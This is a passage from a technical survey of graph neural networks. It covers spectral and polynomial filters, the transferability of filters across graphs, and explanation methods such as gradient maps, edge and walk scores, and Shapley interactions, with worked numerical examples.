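Bruna and colleagues trained one weight per eigenvector, so a filter on $n$ nodes needs at most $n$ weights instead of the $n^2$ of a fully connected layer.

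On the path, a person can interpret such weights. If training produced (1, 0.5, 0), the filter would keep the average, halve the difference between the two ends, and remove any contrast between the middle and the ends. For a signal that is 1 on node 1 and 0 elsewhere, the output would be (0.583, 0.333, 0.083).

Filters are harder to interpret on larger graphs. Bruna and colleagues observe that most graphs have meaningful eigenvectors only at the smooth end of the spectrum, so many weights would apply to patterns that nobody can describe. They also warn that one can't in general think of these filters as templates that slide across the graph, which is how people read a 3×3 kernel.

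Bruna and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, keeping only 400 randomly chosen pixels so that ordinary convolution no longer applied. A fully connected network with 360,000 weights had an error rate of 1.8%. A spectral network with 3,200 weights had an error rate of 2.6%, and its filters spread over large parts of the image. They then made the weights vary smoothly from one eigenvector to the next by training only a few and interpolating the rest. The filters became local and detected similar features in different places, and such a network matched the 1.8% error rate with 5,000 weights. So a network on a fixed graph can learn filters that somewhat resemble those of an image network, at least if the graph comes from an image.

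### What one more edge does

Joining nodes 1 and 3 turns the path into a triangle, whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. A triangle has no ends and no middle, so the description of the weights above no longer applies. The vectors (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) are still eigenvectors, but they now share an eigenvalue, so every mixture of them is an eigenvector too, and software may return any perpendicular pair. The filter's output depends on which vector the software lists second. The table gives the results for the same signal, along with those of another filter, $I - 0.3L$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

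| Filter | Path | Triangle, (1, 0, −1) second | Triangle, (1, −2, 1) second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.583, 0.333, 0.083) | (0.583, 0.333, 0.083) | (0.417, 0.167, 0.417) |
| $I - 0.3L$ | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |

Neither triangle result in the first row makes sense. Nodes 2 and 3 now have identical positions relative to node 1, so permutation symmetry requires them to get the same output, but their outputs differ in both results.

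Near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties. If the new edge has strength $t$, the pattern (1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue $1 + 2t$, and (1, −2, 1) keeps its eigenvalue of 3. At $t = 0.99$, (1, 0, −1) comes second and gets the weight 0.5. At $t = 1.01$, it comes third and gets 0. The output jumps from (0.583, 0.333, 0.083) to (0.417, 0.167, 0.417), although the graph has hardly changed. A graph with a fourth node also has a fourth eigenvector, for which training supplied no weight.

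*Graph Neural Networks with convolutional ARMA filters* (2019) concludes that such networks can't classify graphs, since in that task every input has a different structure. When Veličković and colleagues introduced the GAT, they made a broader claim about all the spectral approaches they reviewed, including the GCN. They wrote that the learned filters depend on the Laplacian's eigenvectors, so a model trained on one structure can't be applied directly to another. This is true of filters with one weight per eigenvector but not of the GCN, as the second row of the table suggests.

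### Polynomial filters

The filter $I - 0.3L$ gives one definite answer on each graph because it never refers to individual eigenvectors. It is the simplest case of a design from Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, who replaced the free weights with a polynomial in the Laplacian:

$$y = \left(\theta_0 I + \theta_1 L + \theta_2 L^2 + \dots + \theta_{K-1} L^{K-1}\right) x$$

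The filter has $K$ weights, whatever the size of the graph. Each multiplication by $L$ moves information one step along the edges, so the filter reaches at most $K-1$ steps. That is why node 3 of the path gets 0 from $I - 0.3L$. The computation also takes time in proportion to the number of edges and needs no eigenvectors. (In practice Defferrard and colleagues used Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers, and the network is widely known as ChebNet.)

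A polynomial filter can still be described in terms of frequencies. It multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\theta_0 + \theta_1\lambda + \theta_2\lambda^2 + \dots$, so the weight depends on the frequency's value, not its place in the list. The filter $I - 0.3L$ gives the path's three patterns the weights 1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the triangle's three patterns the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The triangle's tied patterns have the same weight, so how the software picks them no longer affects the filter's output.

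Polynomials in the Laplacian have the drawback of ignoring direction. Away from the borders of a pixel grid, they must treat a pixel's left and right neighbours alike, so no choice of weights yields the vertical-edge detector described at the start. This made little difference on MNIST, where Defferrard and colleagues' network classified 99.14% of digits correctly, compared with 99.33% for an ordinary convolutional network.

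Kipf and Welling cut the polynomial off after the linear term to obtain the GCN. Each layer uses the graph's edges and a weight matrix over feature channels, but no eigenvectors, so it runs on any graph whose nodes have the same kinds of features.

The same filter can have a different effect on another graph, however. On the path, $I - 0.3L$ smooths the signal because it shrinks the sharper patterns most. On a star with one hub and four other nodes, the sharpest pattern sets the hub against the rest and has eigenvalue 5. The filter multiplies this pattern by −0.5, which reverses the contrast as well as shrinking it. Normalising the Laplacian by the nodes' numbers of neighbours helps, since its eigenvalues then stay between 0 and 2. *Spectral Multigraph Networks for Discovering and Fusing Relationships in Molecules* (2018) argues on these grounds that polynomial filters depend only weakly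 on the graph. *Deep Learning on Attributed Graphs* (2019) argues instead that the weights remain tied to the training graph's Laplacian, and cites an experiment in which ChebNet failed to generalise to other structures.

### Conditions under which filters transfer

In *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Levie, Huang and colleagues set out to disprove, with a theorem, the idea that spectral filters can't transfer between graphs. In their account, the original objection applied only to filters with one weight per eigenvector, and later papers wrongly extended it to filters that are functions of the Laplacian.

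Their theorem concerns two graphs that sample the same continuous space, such as two meshes of the same surface. Take a signal $s$ on the space. One can filter it there directly, or sample it at the graph's nodes, filter it on the graph and interpolate the result back. For a filter $g$, the two results differ by at most

$$\|g(\mathcal L)s - R\,g(\Delta)\,S s\| \;\le\; C_1\,\|\mathcal L s - R\,\Delta\, S s\| \;+\; C_2\,\|s - R S s\|$$

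where $\mathcal L$ and $\Delta$ are the Laplacians of the space and the graph, $S$ samples and $R$ interpolates. The first term on the right measures how badly the graph's Laplacian imitates the space's, and the second how much of the signal sampling destroys. If both are small for two graphs, the filter does nearly the same thing on each, even if they differ in size and share no nodes.

The theorem requires that the filter's response not change too steeply with frequency and that the signal not vary too sharply. For whole networks, Levie and colleagues also require that the nonlinear function and the pooling nearly commute with sampling. The bound then grows linearly with the number of layers, or quadratically if the layers add constant terms.

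The largest assumption is that the graphs share a common space. Meshes plainly do. For citation networks, Levie and colleagues postulate a continuum of papers in which distance reflects the chance of a citation, but say they do not try to characterise it. The assumption is even harder to justify for two different molecules. Each is an object in space, but they are not samples of the same object, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a filter plays the same role in both.

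Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the space with a graphon. This is a function $W(u,v)$ that gives the strength of the edge between any two points $u$ and $v$ of the interval from 0 to 1, and one can think of it as a graph with a continuum of nodes. Evaluating it at $n$ evenly spaced points gives an ordinary weighted graph. If the same network runs on two such graphs with $n_1$ and $n_2$ nodes, its outputs differ by an amount of order

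$$n_1^{-1/2} + n_2^{-1/2}$$

For two graphs of 10,000 nodes this is 0.02, but for two of 18 nodes, the size of a typical QM9 molecule, it is 0.47, and the bound multiplies it by a constant that grows with the network's depth and width. The guarantee is therefore for large graphs. The graphon, the signal and the filters must also vary smoothly, and each filter must respond identically to all patterns whose eigenvalues are close to zero. Ruiz and colleagues use eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, where those near zero tend to belong to fine detail. A filter that separates more of these patterns has a weaker guarantee. The nonlinear functions between layers reduce this trade-off somewhat by moving part of the fine detail into the range where filters can respond to it.

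The 2020 theorem does not cover graphs with randomly drawn edges or sparse graphs, in which each node has few neighbours compared with the size of the graph, so it excludes most citation networks and molecules. A follow-up, *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2021), covers random edges, and *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) develops a limit theory for sparse graphs. *On the Convergence and Size Transferability of Continuous-depth Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves similar bounds for networks whose layers form a continuous process, again for structurally similar graphs. *Fractional Laplace Neural Operators* (2026) notes that transfer requires using the same weights at two graph sizes, but that doing so does not show that the outputs converge. It describes its own experiment as a demonstration of shared weights only.

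### The same molecule at two resolutions

In *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions*, Koke, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a case where transfer fails badly. They trained networks on QM7, a set of small organic molecules, to predict the energy needed to pull a molecule apart. In their graphs, edges are stronger between closer atoms. They then tested the networks on coarser graphs of molecules from the same set, in which each hydrogen had merged with the heavier atom next to it.

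The average error rose from 63.6 to 136.7 kilocalories per mole for a GCN, from 66.7 to 447.8 for ChebNet, and from about 17 to 658 for GIN. The networks' internal representations of a molecule also differed greatly between its detailed and coarse graphs. This may matter more for interpretation than the errors do, because a feature identified in the detailed graphs might not appear in the coarse ones.

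Koke and colleagues traced the failure to how GCN and similar layers scale their inputs. Suppose an edge of strength 1 joins two carbon atoms, and each carbon also has a hydrogen attached with strength $\omega$. If we ignore each node's edge to itself, a GCN divides the carbon–carbon edge by $1 + \omega$. As the hydrogens move closer, $\omega$ grows, and at $\omega = 99$ only 0.01 of the carbons' signal gets through. In the coarse graph, where each hydrogen has merged with its carbon, the same edge has its full strength of 1. The signal between the carbons therefore shrinks toward zero as the detailed graph approaches the coarse one, instead of approaching full strength.

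This is consistent with the bound of Levie and colleagues, which is small only when one graph's Laplacian approximates the other's. Here the normalised Laplacians do not converge. Koke and colleagues propose layers built from $e^{-tL}$, which describes how heat would spread over the graph in time $t$, and prove that these layers behave continuously. Heat evens out almost at once across a very strong edge, so two tightly bound atoms act as one node.

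### Training on one graph

Weights can also be learned from a single graph without being tied to it. The usual experiment on Cora is transductive, meaning that the labelled documents and those to classify are in the same graph. A GCN trained this way has weights for words, not for documents or eigenvectors, so it would run on any other citation network with the same word list. The experiment doesn't measure how well it would do there. Veličković and colleagues did test performance on new graphs, using a protein dataset with 20 graphs for training, two for tuning and two held out for the final test.

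Levie and colleagues trained networks on a single graph, so that any success on other graphs had to come from the networks' design. A network trained on many graphs can instead learn to cope with variety. They trained on MNIST images at one resolution, 56 by 56 pixels, and tested at coarser ones. Accuracy fell gradually, and more slowly for a spectral network than for a spatial one of the same size. This is encouraging, but the test covered only grids. Nilsson and Bresson (2020), in *An Experimental Study of the Transferability of Spectral Graph Networks*, later reported good results for spectral networks on benchmarks with graphs of varying size and connectivity. Those networks were trained on many graphs, so the results don't show how much of their success came from design and how much from training.

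Ruiz and colleagues trained on random parts of Cora, a real network of documents, with proportionally fewer labels, and then ran the same weights on the whole graph. When the part had 271 nodes, accuracy was 25.3% on the part and 27.9% on the whole; with 1,354 nodes, it was 36.6% and 41.8%. The average relative gap shrank from 23.1% to 15.4%, as the theory would suggest, although Cora is too sparse for the theorem to cover. Even the best of these classifiers labels fewer than half of the documents correctly. Similar accuracy on a graph and a part of it is also much weaker evidence of transfer than success on an unrelated graph.

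Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, explain that it is hard to draw general conclusions from a single graph because its nodes are not independent examples, so the standard theory of learning doesn't apply. Their analysis adds a transferability error to the usual sources of error, to account for the difference between the network's expected performance on graphs the size of the training graph and the limit of that performance as graphs grow. This error may not vanish, and for some families of graphs there may be no prediction rule whose performance approaches a limit.

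### Findings that hold on one graph

A description of what a filter does on one graph may be wrong on another, even if the weights transfer perfectly. Someone who studied $I - 0.3L$ only at the ends of the path would report that a node keeps 70% of its own value. In the triangle, where every node has two neighbours, a node keeps 40%, and at the hub of the star the figure is −20%. On all three graphs, the filter adds 0.3 of each neighbour's value to a node and subtracts 0.3 of the node's own value for each neighbour. Finding this rule requires looking at nodes with different numbers of neighbours or reading the formula, and the formula can rarely be read in a trained network with many channels and layers.

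The same caution applies to a claim such as "this channel responds to well-connected documents" if the only evidence is from Cora. Well-connected documents in Cora may tend to be about a particular topic, which might not be true in another citation network. Testing the channel on a second graph, or on a copy of Cora with some of its edges rearranged, would help show whether it responds to connections or to topic.

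Some networks only need to work on one graph. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, always runs on the same mesh of points around the globe, so researchers can draw its internal features as maps. A finding about that mesh is useful even if it doesn't apply to other graphs, such as those of molecules.

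## Scoring nodes, edges and walks

The simplest way to explain a single prediction is to score every node, as a heat map scores every pixel. Node scores can't show which nodes affected the prediction jointly, so later methods also score edges, walks and groups of nodes, which usually takes more computation.

### Heat maps over nodes

Pope and colleagues adapted three kinds of image heat map to the GCN. Their networks have three GCN layers, average each channel over all nodes, and compute the score of each class as a weighted sum of these averages. If $F_{k,n}$ is the value of channel $k$ at node $n$ after the last layer, $N$ is the number of nodes and $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, the class score is

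$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_n F_{k,n}$$

The gradient map measures how fast this score rises as a node's features $X_n$ increase:

$$L_{\text{grad}}[n]=\left\|\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right)\right\|$$

The ReLU drops any feature whose increase would lower the score, and the double bars denote the length of the remaining vector. The map works for any differentiable network. It assumes that a small change to a feature is meaningful, which is doubtful if the feature records an atom's element.

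Class activation mapping (CAM) scores each node by its state after the last layer:

$$L_{\text{CAM}}[n]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c\,F_{k,n}\Big)$$

The class score is the average, over all nodes, of the bracketed sums, so without the ReLU this map would divide the score exactly among the nodes. The method only works if averaging and a linear classifier directly follow the last graph layer. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by replacing $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$, and can use any layer. For the last layer of Pope and colleagues' networks, the two maps are the same.

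Excitation backpropagation starts with a total of 1 at the class and passes it back to the inputs. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their values times the connecting weights. Where a layer pools neighbours, node $n$ receives

$$p(n)=\sum_m \frac{V_{nm}F_n}{\sum_{n'}V_{n'm}F_{n'}}\;p(m)$$

where $V$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $p(m)$ is the share that has reached node $m$. The method ignores negative weights, so evidence against a class drops out. A contrastive version computes a second map for that evidence and subtracts it.

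The maps can differ even in the four-node example. Suppose the network's class score is the sum of the four final values, which is 22.

| Node | Feature | Gradient map | CAM | Excitation backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 5 | 45% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 12 | 7 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 6 | 5 | 55% |

C has the highest gradient because raising its feature by 1 would add 12 to the total. But its feature is 0, so that feature contributes nothing. CAM also ranks C first, because more of the signal ends up there than at any other node. Excitation backpropagation traces the total of 22 back to the input features, attributing 10 to A and 12 to D. Each method measures something different, so someone who sees only one of these maps could easily mistake what it shows.

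### A comparison on photographs and molecules

Pope and colleagues compared the maps on scene graphs and molecular graphs. In a scene graph, each node is an object in a photograph, with 2,048 numbers from an image network as its features, and edges join related objects. One network distinguished country scenes from urban scenes, and another distinguished indoor scenes from outdoor scenes. Three more classified molecules by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier (BBBP), inhibit the enzyme β-secretase (BACE) or activate the oestrogen receptor (TOX21).

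In this study, fidelity is the fall in accuracy after masking every node with a score above 0.01. Contrastivity is the percentage of highlighted nodes that appear in only one of the two classes' maps. Sparsity is the percentage of nodes that neither map highlights. The cells below give the three figures in that order.

| Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
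| Gradient map | 0.40 / 0.0 / 11.7 | 0.40 / 0.2 / 14.2 | 0.19 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.38 / 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.53 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.25 / 100 / 2.8 | 0.25 / 100 / 2.6 | 0.17 / 100 / 6.3 | 0.36 / 100 / 9.4 | 0.11 / 100 / 4.9 |
| Grad-CAM, average of layers | 0.26 / 58.4 / 0.6 | 0.24 / 59.9 / 0.6 | 0.17 / 41.1 / 0.0 | 0.38 / 29.2 / 0.0 | 0.17 / 44.0 / 0.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 / 29.7 / 60.9 | 0.06 / 68.4 / 64.3 | 0.18 / 50.9 / 40.4 | 0.38 / 60.3 / 51.4 | 0.19 / 49.1 / 30.1 |
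| Contrastive version | 0.07 / 81.5 / 59.4 | 0.04 / 73.4 / 76.3 | 0.18 / 97.0 / 40.5 | 0.35 / 97.0 / 53.0 | 0.12 / 97.2 / 31.3 |

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for moderately sized graphs and contrastive excitation backpropagation for large ones, where a reader needs a short list of nodes. They consider the gradient map unsuitable for explaining a particular class, despite its high fidelity, because it highlights the same nodes for both classes.

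The fidelity figures are hard to compare because the methods mask different numbers of nodes. On the molecules, the gradient map highlights more than 99% of the atoms, so masking them leaves almost nothing. On BACE, excitation backpropagation causes the same fall in accuracy while masking no more than half of the atoms. The numbers differ partly because the threshold for highlighting an atom is only 0.01. The scores for a molecule sum to 1 over both classes, so if a molecule had 25 atoms and all scored equally, each would get 0.02 per class, twice the threshold.

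Grad-CAM's contrastivity of nearly 100% is also partly due to its formula. With two classes, training pushes their weights in opposite directions, so a node with a positive sum for one class tends to have a negative sum for the other. The ReLU then sets the negative sum to zero.

### What node scores leave out

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) tested explanation methods from image networks on a task with a known mechanism. In its graphs of people, a sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or their contact is only "virtual". The network predicts who is sick after one step.

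A gradient-based map attributed one infection mainly to the infected person's own state, since a person who starts out sicker ends up sicker. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the results of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) more natural. LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the input. Unlike excitation backpropagation, it keeps negative contributions. For this infection, LRP gave positive scores to the sick neighbour and to the fact that the contact was not virtual, and a negative score to the fact that the person had been healthy.

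This works for the contact because the edge has a feature. If edges have no features, or all have the same ones, neither gradients nor relevance reach them, even though the presence of an edge is informative. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest collecting the relevance at every message-passing step, which shows the path from one node to another. They also warn that pooling with a maximum passes on only one input. If two sick neighbours could each explain an infection, the explanation may include only one.

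Schnake and colleagues add that a node score does not show whether a node matters by itself or through its connections. In the four-node example, node scores show that A accounts for 3 of C's 7, but not that 1 of those 3 comes through B.

### Scores for edges

One way to score edges is to attach a gate to each, a number that multiplies every message the edge carries. A gate of 1 leaves the edge unchanged and a gate of 0 silences it. With plain sums, C's value after two layers is

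$$h_C = 2\,g_{AC} + g_{AB}\,g_{BC} + 4\,g_{CD}$$

which is 7 when all gates are 1. The simplest scores are the gradient with respect to each gate and the fall in the output after deleting each edge. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient while all the gates open together from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e=\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_e}\right|_{\text{all gates}\,=\,\alpha} d\alpha$$

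*A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) applied this formula to graphs of tissue tiles and added up the edge scores at each tile to find which tiles mattered for predicting a tumour's stage. For C's value, the three methods give these scores:

| Edge | Gradient | Fall on deletion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
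| C–D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Deletion counts the walk A–B–C twice, because removing either edge breaks it. Integrated gradients divides the walk's contribution of 1 between the two edges.

For D's value of 5, the plain gradient would credit the edge C–D with all 5. Integrated gradients also corrects this, giving C–D 2.5, of which 1 is for the message from D to C and 1.5 for the message from C to D. It gives another 0.5 to A–C. The remaining 2 comes from D's own feature, which does not depend on any edge.

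The scores always sum to the difference between the output with all edges and the output with none. But Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, caution that individual scores and their ranking can be wrong even when the sum is correct. If the difference is 7, for example, scores of 7, 0, 0 and 0 would also have the correct sum. They also show that the ranking in a GCN or GAT can depend on whether the gate acts before or after the network computes its scaling or attention, since both count as "removing an edge".

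The method also handles long paths poorly. If a walk crosses $k$ different edges and every gate is at $\alpha$, the walk's contribution is multiplied by $\alpha^k$, and integrating over $\alpha$ gives each edge only $1/k$ of the full contribution. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that integrated gradients systematically underestimates information that crosses many edges. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object more generally that the method assumes continuous data. They propose a version for discrete graphs and report that it identified important features better on three real datasets.

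Separate gates for each layer avoid the double counting. A walk takes exactly one step per layer, so the steps in any single layer, including those that stay at a node, account for every walk once. In the second layer, C's 7 is the sum of 3 from C itself, 1 from A, 1 from B and 2 from D. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradients and deletions give identical scores for such steps in a linear network. For networks with ReLUs, it proves only a result about averages, assuming that each ReLU is active independently and with the same probability.

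He, Rafiey and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of single edges from 1 to 0 in trained networks and checked whether the gradient changed sign. It seldom did in node classification, but it did for almost all edges in graph classification. In the graph classification networks, the gradient on the intact graph may therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of deleting an edge.

Deleting one edge at a time can't show that an effect is joint, because the scores of 1 for A–B and B–C look like two separate effects. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, which can matter far more as a whole than the separate scores of its bonds suggest. They therefore divide the graph into blocks around well-connected nodes and delete each block as a unit.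 Single deletions can also miss an effect entirely if the network pools with a maximum. For example, if either of two sick neighbours is enough to infect a person, deleting one edge changes nothing, but deleting both prevents the infection.

Edge scores also leave routes ambiguous. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic jam at a crossroads where two roads in and two roads out all have high scores. A planner who wants to build an overpass can't tell from these scores which outgoing road the traffic from each incoming road takes.

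### Scores for walks

GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced, scores walks by applying LRP one layer at a time and recording the nodes along the way. In the last layer, C's 7 splits as above. One layer further back, C's 3 comes from A (1) and D (2), B's 1 comes from A, and the amounts at A and D come from their own features. This gives the five walks already mentioned: A–A–C, A–B–C and A–C–C, scoring 1 each, and D–D–C and D–C–C, scoring 2 each.

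In a GCN, each node has many channels, and the rule for one step back is

$$R_{jK\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{k\ldots}\,,\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

Here $J$ and $K$ are nodes in consecutive layers, $j$ and $k$ are channels of those nodes, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the edge, $h_j$ is the value of channel $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is a trained weight. $R_{k\ldots}$ is the relevance that has reached channel $k$ along the later part of the walk, and the fraction is the share of it that $j$ receives.

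The user chooses $\gamma$, and different values can give different explanations of the same prediction. At $\gamma=0$, the rule amounts to multiplying gradients by inputs at each step, which gives noisy scores in deep networks. A larger $\gamma$ gives positive weights more influence and produces steadier scores. However, Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that GNN-LRP can then be justified only layer by layer, not by a single formula.

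To test the scores, Schnake and colleagues removed nodes in the order that should disturb the output least. For a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the average disturbance was 20.1 with walk scores, 20.4 with edge scores from GNNExplainer, 21.2 with LRP scores for nodes and 22.9 in random order. When they instead added nodes to raise the output as fast as possible, GNNExplainer did slightly better than walks, with 20.2 against 20.1. Walks had a clearer advantage on the image network VGG-16, where removing nodes caused a disturbance of 6.1 with walks and 6.7 with LRP node scores. Walks improve on simpler scores in most of these tests, but often only slightly, and their main advantage is that they show routes through the graph.

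Scoring walks also takes a lot of computation, because the basic procedure needs a forward and backward pass for every walk. The four-node graph has 38 walks if the network has two layers, 120 with three, 380 with four and 1,204 with five. Each extra layer multiplies the number by about 3.2 here, and by 11 in a graph where every node has ten neighbours.

### Finding the important walks without listing them all

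*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* finds the best walks without trying every one, using the same reasoning as route planners. If the best route between two cities passes through a certain town, its last part must be the best route from that town to the destination. The algorithm works back from the output one layer at a time and stores only the best continuation from each channel of each node. To find the next-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first depart from the best one, and searches each group. The computation needed to find the best walk grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

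This is exact for walks through single channels. Walks through nodes are harder because each one's score sums the scores of many channel walks, and the best continuation from a node can depend on which channels carried the signal there. AMP-ave, the algorithm for node walks, handles this by averaging over channels. Compared with complete lists of walks on small graphs, its results were accurate for $\gamma$ of at least 0.2 but not for $\gamma = 0$.

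The same study simulated an infection among 1,000 people over four steps and trained a four-layer GCN to predict who would catch it. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection 94.2% of the time. Finding the highest-scoring walk took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds. Scoring every walk would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

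He, Rafiey and colleagues instead combine the channels only at the last layer, and state that this finds the best node walk exactly. On a similar infection task, their algorithm recovered 99.1% of the true paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.1%, in about the same time. But they compared the two at $\gamma=0$, where AMP-ave is known to do badly, so the gap may be smaller at the usual settings.

A list of top walks also gives the strongest evidence for a prediction but leaves out most of the evidence against it, which full GNN-LRP would show. Nor is the list enough to measure how much a ring of atoms contributes, because that requires the sum over all the walks inside the ring. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong et al., 2022) provides a way to compute that sum without listing the walks.

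### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who cooperate. To explain a network, one treats parts of the input as the players and the output as the payout. Let $\nu(T)$ be the output when only the players in the set $T$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$, out of $n$ players, is

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\})-\nu(T)\big]$$

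This is the average change in the output when $i$ joins, over all orders in which the players could arrive. If the players are the edges of the four-node graph, A–B adds 1 to C's value if B–C is already there and 0 otherwise. A–B arrives after B–C in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In this example, the Shapley values match those from integrated gradients.

Gui and colleagues treated the walks, which they call message flows, as the players. A flow can't be removed by itself, because other flows share its steps. Their method, FlowX, therefore removes single steps in random order and divides each change in the output evenly among the flows that the removal cuts off. It repeats this for about 50 random orders, then trains weights that adjust the scores according to whether the user wants a necessary or a sufficient explanation.

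Dividing the credit evenly gives some of it to the wrong flows. Suppose the step from C to itself in the second layer is removed first. C's value falls by 3, and the removal eliminates the four flows that reach C from A, B, C and D in the first layer. Each gets a credit of 0.75, although the flows from B and C carry only zeros. Averaging over many removal orders does not correct this error, because offsetting it would require a removal that raises C's value, and this example has none.

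Gui and colleagues nevertheless report that FlowX gives better explanations than ten other methods, including GNN-LRP. They criticise GNN-LRP because methods that multiply gradients by inputs can fail a basic check of whether the explanation changes when one randomises the network's weights. FlowX still keeps a score for every flow, so it does not solve the problem of the large number of flows.

### Interactions and small receptive fields

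A Shapley value still assigns everything to single players. In C's value, 1 unit belongs to A–B and B–C jointly, and a score of 0.5 for each hides this. The Möbius interaction of a set $S$ isolates what its members achieve only together:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T)$$

For the pair A–B and B–C, this is $1-0-0+0=1$. The edge A–C has an interaction of 2, C–D has 4 and every other set has 0, so the interactions match the formula for $h_C$ term by term. In larger graphs the full list is too long to read, because every subset has its own interaction. Shapley interactions shorten the list by dividing the contributions of large groups among groups of, say, at most two or three players.

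Computing any of these normally requires running the network on every subset of the input. A molecule with 30 atoms has $2^{30}$ subsets, or about a billion. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 7,693 runs for one such molecule without approximation. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, treats nodes as players and masks an absent node by replacing its features with their averages over the graph, leaving the edges in place.

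The saving comes from the limited receptive field, because a group of nodes that doesn't fit inside a node's receptive field has no interaction in that node's state. If the network then sums or averages the states and applies a linear output layer, no new interactions arise. It is therefore enough to run the network on subsets that fit inside some node's receptive field, and their number is at most

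$$\sum_{i} 2^{|N_i^{(\ell)}|}$$

where $N_i^{(\ell)}$ is the receptive field of node $i$ after $\ell$ layers. In a chain of 30 nodes with a two-layer network, no receptive field has more than five nodes, and only 432 subsets qualify.

The number of runs grows linearly with the size of the graph but exponentially with the size of the receptive field. If a single node has an edge to every other node, the number returns to $2^n$. Adding layers also increases it. On Mutagenicity, a set of about 4,300 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the method needed about 100,000 times fewer runs than a full enumeration for one-layer networks, but only about 100 times fewer for three-layer ones. For dense graphs, Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximate version that ignores interactions among large groups.

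The requirement that the output layer be linear matters, though a common design meets it. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a small nonlinear network, interactions appeared between atoms that share no receptive field, but the scores for single atoms and pairs stayed similar. They note that many other methods based on Shapley values, including SubgraphX, implicitly treat such distant interactions as negligible.

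The results can show more than a heat map can. In one 21-atom molecule, a network that detects benzene rings had its largest positive interaction among exactly the six carbons of the ring. In a molecule that causes mutations, the interactions along the bonds of the NO₂ groups mattered more than the nitrogen atoms alone. Both results agree with chemistry, and they can't be due to sampling error because the computation is exact.

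But the scores are exact only for the chosen way of masking, and that choice affects them a great deal. In the earlier example of C's value, with nodes as players, masking by setting a feature to 0 gives Shapley values of 3 for A, 4 for D and 0 for B and C. If masking uses the average feature, 0.75, the output is 9 when every node is masked, and the Shapley values are 0.75 for A, −2.25 for B, −3 for C and 2.5 for D. Both sets are correct, but the second measures each node against an average node, so B and C count against the output because their features are below average.

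Muschalik and colleagues suggest that their results could also apply to convolutional networks, whose receptive fields are limited too. But after two layers with 3×3 kernels, an interior pixel's receptive field has 25 pixels and about 34 million subsets, compared with 7,693 runs for the whole 30-atom molecule. This kind of analysis is therefore easier for a small molecule with few bonds per atom than for a photograph.

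## Finding the subgraph behind a prediction

Scores for edges or walks leave readers to work out which ones belong together. Other methods return an explanation subgraph, a part of the input graph identified as responsible for the prediction. Some look for a small part that is enough to produce the prediction, and others look for the smallest change to the graph that would change the prediction.

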